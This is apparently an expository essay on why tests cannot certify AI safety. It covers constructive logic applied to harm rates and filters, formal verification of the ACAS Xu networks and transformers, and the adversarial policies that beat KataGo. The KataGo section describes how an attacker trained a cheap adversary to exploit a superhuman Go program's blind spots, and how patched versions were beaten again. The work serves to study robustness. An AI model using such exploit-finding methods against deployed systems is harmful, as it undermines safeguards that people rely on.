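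Whether this refutes LLPO depends on what else one assumes. Rathjen (2018), in *Constructive Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory and the limited principle of omniscience*, notes that LPO is incompatible with Russian constructivism, while LLPO is largely compatible with one form of its central thesis, that every function from whole numbers to whole numbers is computable. This compatibility does not conflict with the list of machines, which rules out a single computable function that identifies a clean half for each of them. LLPO implies only that, for each machine separately, one half or the other is clean. Combining these facts into one function requires a form of the axiom of choice, which some constructive systems leave out. A company that wants a procedure for finding a clean half of every machine needs such a function, and no computable one exists.

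Brattka and Gherardi (2009), in *Weihrauch Degrees, Omniscience Principles and Weak Computability*, count how often a machine has to revise its output before it is right. LLPO is impossible with no revisions, but one is enough. The company can name A and switch to B if A fails. This is sensible if the engineers run their tests on copies that no user can reach. On a live system, the company would switch only after the one failure that will ever occur. As long as A keeps passing, nobody can tell whether the current answer is final.

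It may also be better to keep both filters. If a harmful exchange has to get past both, then both would have to fail, and the guarantee rules that out. The pair then has a certificate even though neither filter has one. The company needs LLPO only if it wants to drop one filter, perhaps to save money, and keep one that never fails.

### Why LLPO is weaker than LPO

LPO implies WLPO, which is enough to pick a clean half, so LPO also implies LLPO. LLPO does not imply LPO, because LLPO sometimes allows two right answers, while the question of whether a system ever fails has only one.

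Suppose somebody owned a device that solved LLPO. It would take any sequence with at most one 1 and name a clean half. Suppose also that a program could use this device once to find out whether a given system ever fails. When the sequence is all 0s, the device may name either half, so the program has to reach the right verdict in both cases. But such a program could manage without the device:

1. Run two copies of the program. One assumes that the device named the even half, and the other assumes that it named the odd half.
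2. Meanwhile, read through the sequence itself. If a 1 turns up in the half that a copy assumed to be clean, discard that copy.
3. Wait until every remaining copy has reached a verdict and the verdicts agree.

A copy with a true assumption never drops out and reaches the right verdict. A copy with a false assumption either reaches the same verdict or drops out when the 1 appears. The wait therefore always ends with the right verdict. An ordinary program could then decide whether any given system ever fails, which the halting problem rules out.

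Brattka and Gherardi prove the much stronger result that even infinitely many such devices working side by side could answer a question with a single right answer only if an ordinary program could already answer it. So a company with an infallible method for choosing between safeguards would be no closer to a general method for telling whether a system is safe.

### Exact limits on harm rates

The same two principles govern comparisons between numbers. Constructively, to know a real number is to have a method that approximates it as closely as anyone asks. Suppose a regulator sets a limit t on a model's harm rate r and wants to know whether r is at most t or at least t. This looks undemanding, because a rate of exactly t may go either way. But a record from the two filters can hide in the digits of r. Let t be 1%, and let r, in percentage points, be

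r = 1 − a₁/2 + a₂/4 − a₃/8 + a₄/16 − …

If A fails, the harm rate r is below 1%. If B fails, r is above 1%, and if neither fails, r is exactly 1%. Showing that r is at most 1% would therefore prove that B never fails, and showing that r is at least 1% would prove that A never fails. A method that could establish one of these bounds for every r would solve LLPO. A program can have this harm rate if it draws a random number between 0 and 1, digit by digit, computes r accurately enough to compare the two, and misbehaves if the number is below r.

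LLPO is also enough to make the comparison. We compute closer and closer approximations to r and write a 0 after each one, except that we write a 1 in the next even place the first time an approximation proves that r is above t, and in the next odd place the first time one proves that r is below t. Since r cannot be both above and below t, the sequence contains at most one 1. By LLPO, either the even places are all 0, in which case r is at most t, or the odd places are all 0, in which case r is at least t.

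Ranking two models by their exact harm rates r and s is the same problem, since it amounts to comparing r − s with 0. Diener proves that LLPO is equivalent to being able to name a smallest number in any finite list of real numbers. The equivalence extends to the greedy algorithm, which builds a solution by repeatedly taking the available item with the lowest weight. Diener adds that the algorithm works without LLPO if its user will accept a total weight within any chosen ε > 0 of the minimum. In the same way, a buyer can always find a model whose harm rate is within a hundredth of a point of the lowest on offer, but cannot always say which model has the lowest.

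Deciding whether r is below, equal to or above t requires LPO, as the coding of test results into binary digits showed for a limit of zero. Ruling out one of the three in advance doesn't necessarily help. *On Generalized Ordered Sets* (2018) shows that LPO would still follow from a method that could decide, given that r is not below t, whether r is equal to t or above it. For example, suppose t is 1% and r is 1% plus the coded number for any system, in percentage points. Then r equals 1% if the system passes every test and exceeds 1% if it ever fails.

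This matters for any rule with a pass mark. "Pass at 1% or less, fail above 1%" resembles the regulator's question, but it requires a rate of exactly 1% to pass. If the rule were applied to the r just described, a fail would lead to a witness and a pass would rule out every failure. A regulator who wanted a correct verdict for every possible rate would therefore need LPO.

### Two limits instead of one

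Constructive mathematicians avoid the problem by using two limits. If a is less than b, one can always establish that r is above a or that r is below b. A fraction q that differs from r by less than half the distance between a and b is enough to do this. If q is at or above the midpoint of a and b, r must be above a, and if q is below the midpoint, r must be below b. Comparing q with the midpoint takes finitely many steps because q is a fraction.

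With limits of 1% and 2%, the midpoint is 1.5% and q has to be accurate to within 0.5 points:

- If q is 1.7%, r lies between 1.2% and 2.2%, so it exceeds 1%.
- If q is 1.3%, r lies between 0.8% and 1.8%, so it is below 2%.
- If q is exactly 1.5%, r lies strictly between 1% and 2%. Both statements are true, and the rule reports that r exceeds 1%.

(An estimate from a sample of conversations is only probably this accurate, so the verdict is then only probably right.)

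Two careful teams may report different things about the same model. If its failure rate is 1.5%, a team with an approximation of 1.4% will correctly report that the rate is below 2%, and a team with an approximation of 1.6% will correctly report that it exceeds 1%. A better procedure would not remove this difference, because a verdict that depended only on the rate would be a function with one value for low rates and another for high ones, so it would have to jump somewhere. Diener lists the existence of a function with a jump as equivalent to WLPO. A regulator who approves models on a report of "below 2%" and rejects them on a report of "exceeds 1%" must accept that, for rates between 1% and 2%, the outcome may depend on which team measured the rate.

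That seems acceptable, since the regulator can set the limits as close together as it likes, and closer limits only require a better approximation. But the regulator has to fix the limits before measuring begins. If it kept narrowing them until a model's rate was clearly above or below 1%, it might never finish, because the rate might be exactly 1%.

The trick works even on the program G, whose single failure is always in the filter that the chooser named. We code G's record into a rate as before and set limits of 1% and 1.1%. The first four results are enough, because a failure at place 5 or later moves the rate by at most 1/32 of a point, and the comparison tolerates errors of just under 0.05 points. A failure at place 9,999 still happens, but it changes the rate by far less than this margin.

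### The worst input

Late failures matter a great deal when we ask how badly a system behaves on its worst input. Each input has its own harm rate, and the worst-case harm rate is the least upper bound of these rates over a stated set of inputs, meaning the smallest number that none of them exceeds.

In classical mathematics, every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. Harm rates never exceed 100%, so their least upper bound, the worst-case harm rate, always exists. The constructive rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Errett Bishop and Douglas Bridges, also requires that for any numbers a < b, one can either show that no member of the set exceeds b or find a member that exceeds a. A tester must therefore either show that no input has a harm rate above b or find an input whose harm rate is above a.

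The condition is necessary because, if the worst-case harm rate is a definite number, we can compare it with a and b. If it is below b, no input has a harm rate above b. If it is above a, then a is not an upper bound, which constructively must mean that we can find an input with a harm rate above a.

The condition is also sufficient, because a tester who can always meet it can approximate the number as closely as anyone wants. The tester starts with the range from 0 to 100% and uses the limits 33⅓% and 66⅔%. The test then establishes either that every input is at or below 66⅔% or that some input is above 33⅓%. Either result cuts off a third of the range. Repeating this on the remaining range narrows it to less than one percentage point after twelve rounds.

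The condition always holds for a finite list of inputs. The tester can find the worst-case harm rate to any desired accuracy by approximating the rate for each input and taking the largest result, although identifying an input with exactly that rate may again require LLPO. A real language model has finitely many inputs, so this method applies in principle, but like Dijkstra's multiplier it has too many to test.

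For an infinite list, meeting the condition again requires LPO. If a system has no randomness, each input has a harm rate of either 0 or 100%. Suppose the limits are 1% and 2%. If the tester can show that no input exceeds 2%, every input has a rate of 0 and the system never fails. If the tester can find an input above 1%, that input has a rate of 100% and is a witness. Someone who could do one or the other for every such system would have LPO. Moving the limits apart to 1% and 99% does not make the task easier, because the tester must still search for the input whose rate matters, and a margin only helps to compare a known rate with a limit.

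With LPO, however, one could always meet the condition. The two-limit comparison is applied to each input in turn, and the input is marked 1 if the comparison shows a rate above a and 0 if it shows a rate below b. By LPO, one can then either find an input marked 1, whose rate is above a, or establish that every input is marked 0, so that no rate exceeds b.

If a red team records the highest harm rate it has found so far, the recorded rates never fall and never exceed 100%. Diener lists the statement that every bounded sequence of this kind converges among the equivalents of LPO. Constructively, convergence means that one can say how far along the sequence to go to get within a given distance of its limit. Each recorded rate is a sound lower bound on the worst case, but it does not establish an upper bound below 100%, however long it stays the same.

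The problem is worse when it is unclear which inputs belong to the set. Suppose the set consists of all the prompts that users will ever send. Users have already sent a harmless one, and the developer knows of another that always causes harm, but not whether anyone will ever send it. With only these two prompts to consider, the worst-case harm rate is 100% if somebody sends the harmful one and 0% if nobody does. Knowing the rate to within 25 points would therefore tell the developer whether anyone will ever send the harmful prompt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a set of this form, with an arbitrary statement in place of the prediction about users, to show that if every bounded set had a least upper bound, the full law of excluded middle would follow.

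The problem so far has been that no single method works for every system. A yes-or-no question about one fixed system is trivially decidable, as with the Goldbach program. But a worst-case harm rate can be uncomputable even for one system, because there may be no program that prints the digits of a number with infinitely many of them. A theorem of Ernst Specker's, also stated in the encyclopedia, gives a rising sequence of fractions between 0 and 1 that approaches no computable number.

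A similar sequence can serve as the harm rates of a single system. Number all programs, and calculate the harm rate of input n by checking which of the first n programs stop within n steps, adding 1/2 if program 1 does, 1/4 if program 2 does, 1/8 if program 3 does, and so on. Anyone can calculate the harm rate of any input exactly. But suppose a program could approximate the worst-case harm rate as closely as anyone asked. To find out whether program 20 ever stops, one could go through the inputs from number 20 onward until the harm rate was less than 1/2²⁰ below the worst case. If program 20 had not stopped by then, it never would, because its share would push the rate above the worst case. The same method would work for every program and so would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No program can therefore compute the worst-case harm rate to every accuracy, even though it is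 a definite number in classical mathematics.

In these examples, the harm rates of the tested inputs put no ceiling on the rates of the rest. Tests can give a ceiling if the inputs fill a bounded region and the tester knows how fast the harm rate can change from one point to another. For limits of 1% and 2%, the tester only needs to choose a finite grid fine enough that every input's rate is within 0.25 percentage points of the rate at some grid point, and to approximate the rate at each grid point to within less than 0.25 points. If every approximation is at most 1.5%, no input exceeds 2%. If one is higher, the rate at that grid point is above 1.25%, which exceeds the lower limit. Under these conditions, the worst-case harm rate is a definite number even constructively. LLPO is needed again only if someone insists on an input that attains that rate exactly.

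## A collision-avoidance network checked over every input in a region

A computer can search some infinite sets of inputs completely in finite time. The best-known example is the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, for which Ulrich Berger wrote a search program in his 1990 doctoral thesis. The computer scientist Martín Escardó explains the program in *Seemingly impossible functional programs*, a guest post on the blog Mathematics and Computation.

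So far, a sequence of bits has recorded the results of many tests, but here a whole sequence b₁b₂b₃… is a single input, such as an endless stream of sensor readings. Suppose a test takes any such stream and returns "yes" if a device fails on it and "no" otherwise. Berger's program takes this test and either produces a stream on which the device fails or establishes that there is none.

### Searching every infinite sequence

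The program builds a candidate stream bit by bit:

1. Find out whether the device fails on any stream that starts with 0.
2. If it does, make the first bit 0. If not, make it 1.
3. Choose the remaining bits in the same way.
4. Run the test on the candidate. If the answer is "no", the device does not fail on any stream.

Step 1 is the same problem with one bit fixed, so the program calls itself. It computes a bit only when the test reads it, which is how it avoids circularity and the need to build an infinite candidate in step 4.

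Suppose the device fails exactly when b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. To find out whether any failing stream starts with 0, the program runs the test on a stream that starts with 0 and whose other bits it has not yet computed. The test reads the 0 and returns "no" without reading further, so the candidate's first bit must be 1. The program then tries a stream that starts with 10. The test reads both bits and returns "yes", so the second bit is 0. The final test needs only these two bits and returns "yes", so the program has found a witness.

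Now suppose the device fails only if b₁ + b₂ = 3, which never happens. The program tries streams that start with 00, 01, 10 and 11, and gets "no" each time. These four runs cover every infinite stream, because the test never reads past the second bit.

This works in general only if there is a limit on how many bits the test reads. A test that always returns an answer reads finitely many bits of each stream, but it might read ten bits of one and a million of another. The following argument shows that a single limit still holds for all streams.

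Suppose there were no such limit. Then either the streams that start with 0 or those that start with 1 would have no limit, because if both halves had one, the larger would work for all streams. We can pick a half without a limit, split it by the second bit, pick a half without a limit again, and so on forever. The chosen bits form one infinite stream, on which the test returns an answer after, say, 50 bits. It must then return the same answer after 50 bits on every stream with the same first 50 bits. So the part picked at the 50th step has a limit, which contradicts how we picked it.

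The property that makes this argument work is called compactness. (Picking a half at each step is an application of LLPO, so the argument is classical. The program itself never has to make that choice.)

On a 2000s laptop, the simplest version of the search took about a minute to find a stream whose bits 10 and 20 differ. A version that skips the bits the test doesn't read did the same for bits 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁰⁰ in less than a hundredth of a second.

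### Why an endless clean record is different

Escardó (2008), in *Exhaustible Sets in Higher-Type Computation*, calls a set searchable if an algorithm can take any test that always returns an answer and either find a member that passes or report that none does. A set of whole numbers is searchable only if it is finite, because searching all the whole numbers for the step at which a machine stops would solve the halting problem. The set of all infinite bit sequences is searchable even though it is far larger than the set of whole numbers, so the size of an infinite set is a poor guide to whether it can be checked completely.

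Berger's program does not settle whether a system will ever fail, because "no failure ever occurs" is not a test of the required kind. On a record of endless passes, a correct test would have to return "yes" after reading finitely many results, but the next result could still be a failure. "No failure in the first million results" does qualify, because it requires reading at most a million results.

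Escardó (2026), in *Compact Totally Separated Types*, ties this exactly to LPO. Suppose a log shows 1 for as long as a system has passed every test and 0 from the first failure onward. A log is then either some number of 1s followed by 0s forever, or 1s forever. The set of all such logs is searchable, and a single run of the test on a well-chosen log is enough:

1. Take the logs with no 1s, one 1, two 1s and so on, and run the test on each in turn. Meanwhile, write a new log c, adding a 1 each time the answer is "no". At the first "yes", switch to 0s for good.
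2. If some log with finitely many 1s gives a "yes", c is the first such log. If none does, c is 1s forever.
3. Run the test on c, working out the entries of c only as the test asks for them. If the answer is "yes", c is an example.
4. If the answer is "no", no log with finitely many 1s gives a "yes", since c would then be the first of them and would give a "yes" too. So c is 1s forever, and the test has just returned "no" on that log as well.

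A method that could decide, for any given log, whether it ever drops to 0 would be equivalent to LPO. So we can search the whole set of logs and still be unable to tell whether a particular log ever drops to 0.

### ACAS Xu

Many engineered systems have compact sets of inputs, such as the infinitely many distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, inclusive. Berger's program does not apply directly, because a yes-or-no test on exact real numbers may never return an answer at a threshold, as with the regulator's pass mark. Escardó notes that it is consistent with constructive mathematics for every yes-or-no function on the real numbers to be constant. Engineers avoid this problem by analysing the formula that a system computes instead of running the system on one input after another.

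The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked an early prototype of these networks.

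Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The choice of network depends on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, which has nine. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The options are "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

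Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot exclude wrong advice at some point between the tested ones. Instead, they stated ten properties, each for a whole region of inputs. One of them concerns an intruder that is

- 1,500 to 1,800 feet away,
- within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead,
- flying almost directly towards the aircraft, and
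- moving at 960 feet per second or more, while the aircraft itself is moving at 980 or more.

"Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score in any such situation. A witness against this property would be five numbers within these limits that give "clear of conflict" the lowest score.

### Cutting the network into linear pieces

Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up, and applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, max(0, x), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Everything else in the network is multiplication by constants and addition.

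If we fix which ReLUs are "on" (passing their input through) and which are "off" (returning 0), the whole network becomes a linear formula, and a failure is a solution to a list of linear inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, either finds a solution or proves that there is none. There are 2³⁰⁰ ways to set 300 units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the infinite region divides into finitely many pieces. A complete check is therefore possible in principle, but there are far too many pieces to check one at a time.

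A network with two hidden units shows how a verifier avoids most of them. It has one input x and computes

u = max(0, x), v = max(0, −x), y = u + v.

Katz and colleagues ask whether any x from 0 to 1 gives an output y between 0.5 and 1. (They describe the output as always equal to the input. Their equations make it equal to x without its sign, which is the same thing in this region.) Their algorithm, Reluplex, starts with every value at 0 and repairs one violation at a time:

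1. The output is too low, so set y = 0.5.
2. Now y is not u + v, so set u = 0.5.
3. Now u is not max(0, x), so set x = 0.5.
4. The second unit now receives −0.5, so v = 0 is still correct.

All the conditions hold, and x = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex did not have to decide in advance whether either unit was on.

Proving that there is no solution usually takes some splitting. Suppose that x may lie anywhere from −1 to 1 and that a failure is an output of 1.1 or more. Neither u nor v can exceed 1, but this shows only that y is at most 2. So we split on the first unit:

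- If it is on, x is at least 0. The second unit then receives a number that is 0 or negative, so v = 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If it is off, x is at most 0. Then u = 0 and y = −x, which is again at most 1.

Neither case allows a failure, so this short argument is a certificate for every x in the region. Two units have four possible on-off settings, but two cases were enough because splitting on one unit also determined the other's setting. If the limit had been 0.9, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 1.

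The same thing happens in the larger ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times, and it keeps tightening the bounds on every value. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was enough to determine the rest.

### How hard the problem can get

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a region contains a failure is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and here one run of the network checks a proposed counterexample. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP reduces to this one. To show this, they translate a standard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. In 3-SAT we have some variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each with three terms joined by "or", and we look for values that make every clause true. The translation is short:

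- Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- A clause with terms p, q and r becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r), which is 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 if none is.
- The output is the sum of all the clauses. With n clauses, it equals n exactly when all of them are true.

The inputs are real numbers from 0 to 1, so the translation must also exclude the values in between, such as ½. The extra units that Katz and colleagues add to do this do not work as printed, because they allow ½. An easy fix is to require x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be 0 for each input, since in this range the expression equals the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

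A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. This is a worst-case result, so we cannot infer from it how long a particular aircraft network will take to verify.

### From days to seconds

In 2017, the aircraft networks took a long time. Katz and colleagues first tried five general-purpose solvers on eight easier questions, with four hours for each. The best solver answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them. The harder properties took it hours or days:

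| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Held for 41; 4 unfinished | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held for all | 8 hours |
| Long time until height separation is lost: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
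| Same, after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

The 35 failures came from a fault in the specification. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and Katz and colleagues later judged this acceptable. The failure in the last row was real, since the counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original lookup table that had already shown up in simulations. The plan was to retrain the network.

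The same ten properties make 186 separate problems across the networks, and these are now easy to solve. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. One of the three tools, PyRAT, solved most of the problems in less than three seconds each.

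The leading tools mostly use the method of the second two-unit example. They compute bounds on the output over the whole region, and if the bounds are too loose, they split the problem and compute tighter ones, often running many cases at once on a graphics processor. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second.

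An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, but each property covers only small changes to one photograph, affecting anywhere from a single pixel to the whole image. The ACAS Xu properties cover much larger parts of the input space. One covers every direction, all distances up to 60,760 feet and the full range of speeds.

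The difficulty also depends on more than size. Relusplitter, one competition entry, makes the same property harder to prove by rewriting a network into an equivalent one in which more ReLUs can switch between on and off. The best result was 38 of 60 on problems with much smaller image classifiers. These problems were chosen partly because α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to finish them in 1,000 seconds.

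### Whether to believe "no counterexample"

A counterexample is a witness that anyone can check by running the network on it. A bare report that a property holds is harder to check. The competition requires a tool that reports a failure to supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, tools that reported a proof lose 150 points instead of gaining the 10 awarded for a correct answer. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can go unnoticed and earn full marks.

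This problem occurs in practice. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or omitted a counterexample they should have supplied. Even α,β-CROWN did so once, on a set of problems in which the designers had hidden counterexamples that the usual attacks tend to miss. Another set tests the verifiers themselves by applying the 3-SAT translation to 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not. Four tools got all 100 right, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, received 14 penalties.

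In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to output a proof whenever they report that a property holds. A small independent program could then check the proof, so users would no longer have to trust the verifier to be correct.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

A proof about real numbers may not hold for the computer on the aircraft. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. With the common 32-bit format, five inputs have at most 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. The deployed network has finitely many possible inputs, but too many to test one by one. The verifier replaces them with an infinite set of real-number inputs, which is easier to reason about.

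The two can come apart completely. Consider a network with one hidden unit that computes

y = max(0, x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for x from 0.5 to 1. In exact arithmetic, y equals x, so it is at least 0.5 everywhere in the region. But the large number is 2²⁴, and the next number that the 32-bit format can hold is 2²⁴ + 2. Adding x therefore changes nothing after rounding, and y comes out as 0. The property "y is at least 0.5" has a valid proof, and every actual run violates it.

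Training is unlikely to produce such a unit, though someone supplying a network could add one deliberately. Smaller errors are common, and they matter when an output is close to its limit. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, so two programs running the same network may disagree.

Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet its limits exactly, and the organisers run the network in one fixed version of the software. If the output counts as a failure only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the result does not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that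 borderline verdicts are now reproducible but still depend on the software.

Verifiers round numbers too. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations when the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues say that this does not guarantee a correct result. PyRAT's developers say it allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The general remedy, which resembles the regulator's two limits, is to prove that a score stays clear of its limit by more than the largest possible total rounding error. The property then also holds for the rounded network.

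None of this establishes that two aircraft will miss each other. The property about the approaching intruder rules out one piece of advice, but it doesn't show that the recommended turn is enough to avoid a collision or that the sensors measured the distance correctly. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with a separate analysis of the lookup table, meant to identify situations from which a collision cannot occur.

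### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to verify. They multiply computed values by one another and use smooth curves where the aircraft networks have only ReLUs, so they do not split into linear pieces. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, meaning that any property they prove does hold, but they may be unable to determine whether a given property holds. The region they check is typically a small box around one input.

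The 2026 competition included two image-classifying transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers had limited them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The task was to show that changing the colour values in an image by at most 1/255 each could not change the classification. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 cases. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but that result deserves caution because the designers had removed nearly all the images for which an attack found a counterexample, so a false proof would probably have gone undetected. ACT also received ten penalties on other problems.

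*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyzes a real language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, but only one layer at a time. It certifies bounds on attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh the other words in a text, when the numbers representing a sample text vary within a small range. The main GPT-2 experiments cover the first two layers and use five sample texts. Such a result can support an explanation of what a layer does near those texts, but it falls far short of proving that the model never gives a harmful reply.

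A small box is also a strange region for text. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and most points near that list correspond to no token. A proof for the box around one prompt may therefore cover no other prompt. The region could instead be the set of all prompts up to some length, but with 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box would, in the worst case, need a number of queries proportional to the size of the set, and concludes that practical verification needs sets with a structure that a proof can use, such as all strings that match a given pattern.

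They also doubt that limiting how fast a model's output can change would help much here, although it made the finite grid work for harm rates. The estimated limits grow looser with every layer, and enforcing a strict limit would prevent the sharp shifts of attention that a model needs to follow an algorithm.

One set of competition problems is meant to avoid the difficulty with text by verifying a filter instead of the language model. The filters are small networks with 128 hidden units that detect, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box containing all their number lists. The verifier then had to show that the filter gave the right answer everywhere in the box. Two tools settled all 1,080 cases,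 proving 418 and finding counterexamples to the other 662. A proof covers the variants the designers generated, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

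## A Go program beaten after a long winning record

The aircraft networks had infinitely many inputs, but a verifier could check them all because nearby inputs share the same linear formula. The board game Go has finitely many positions, but moving one stone can reverse the result, so one position's result may not hold for similar positions. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

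KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores likely continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. An early version, trained for 513 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), had already beaten ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The network they attacked had trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, and they estimate that it was much stronger than any human when using 4,096 visits per move. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo as a practice partner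 since 2019, and to the researchers' knowledge nobody had exploited the weaknesses they found.

### Training an opponent for one victim

The attackers kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When a self-playing program searches ahead, it uses its own network to predict its opponent's moves. The adversary used KataGo's network to predict them instead.

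The adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo, because an untrained player would lose every game to a strong version and learn little. As its win rate rose, it moved on to later versions, and then to versions with more search.

The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game, while a few of the adversary's stones remained in KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules KataGo was set to use, those stones cancelled its points there. Human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting, so whether KataGo's loss counts as a failure depends partly on the specification.

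The researchers then added a rule that KataGo could pass only when passing could not change the result, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But when they repeated the whole attack against this version, the new adversary found a different weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often does not detect the danger until one move before the capture.

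This cyclic attack took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's training. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 36 of 50 games (72%) without the passing rule and with ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. Its strategy is simple enough for a person to use. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no computer assistance. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have since beaten several other leading programs with the same strategy.

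KataGo is much harder to beat in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match reported in 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin received a two-stone advantage and had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He still lost the first game heavily after an unexpected early move, according to 천 (2026), in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*. KataGo's long record was therefore good evidence of how well it plays against people who are trying to play well, but poor evidence of how it would do against an opponent who had studied KataGo instead of Go.

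### Repaired and beaten again

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained network, even when that network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of 400 games against the network at 4,096 visits.

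In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to do better with three defences. The first was more of the same training, in the KataGo networks of December 2023 and May 2024. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new program built around a vision transformer. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so they processed the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why they misjudge large rings.

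| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 KataGo | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 KataGo | "Gift" | 91% | 512 |
| May 2024 KataGo | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the ninth adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by an adversary from outside the arms race | 81% | 512 |
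| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

The gift attack was new. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and then cannot take a stone back because Go forbids a move that would repeat an earlier position. All the other attacks are variations on the ring. Humans find the differences between these variations subtle and can defend against each about equally easily, but the retrained networks did not apply what they had learned from one variation to the next.

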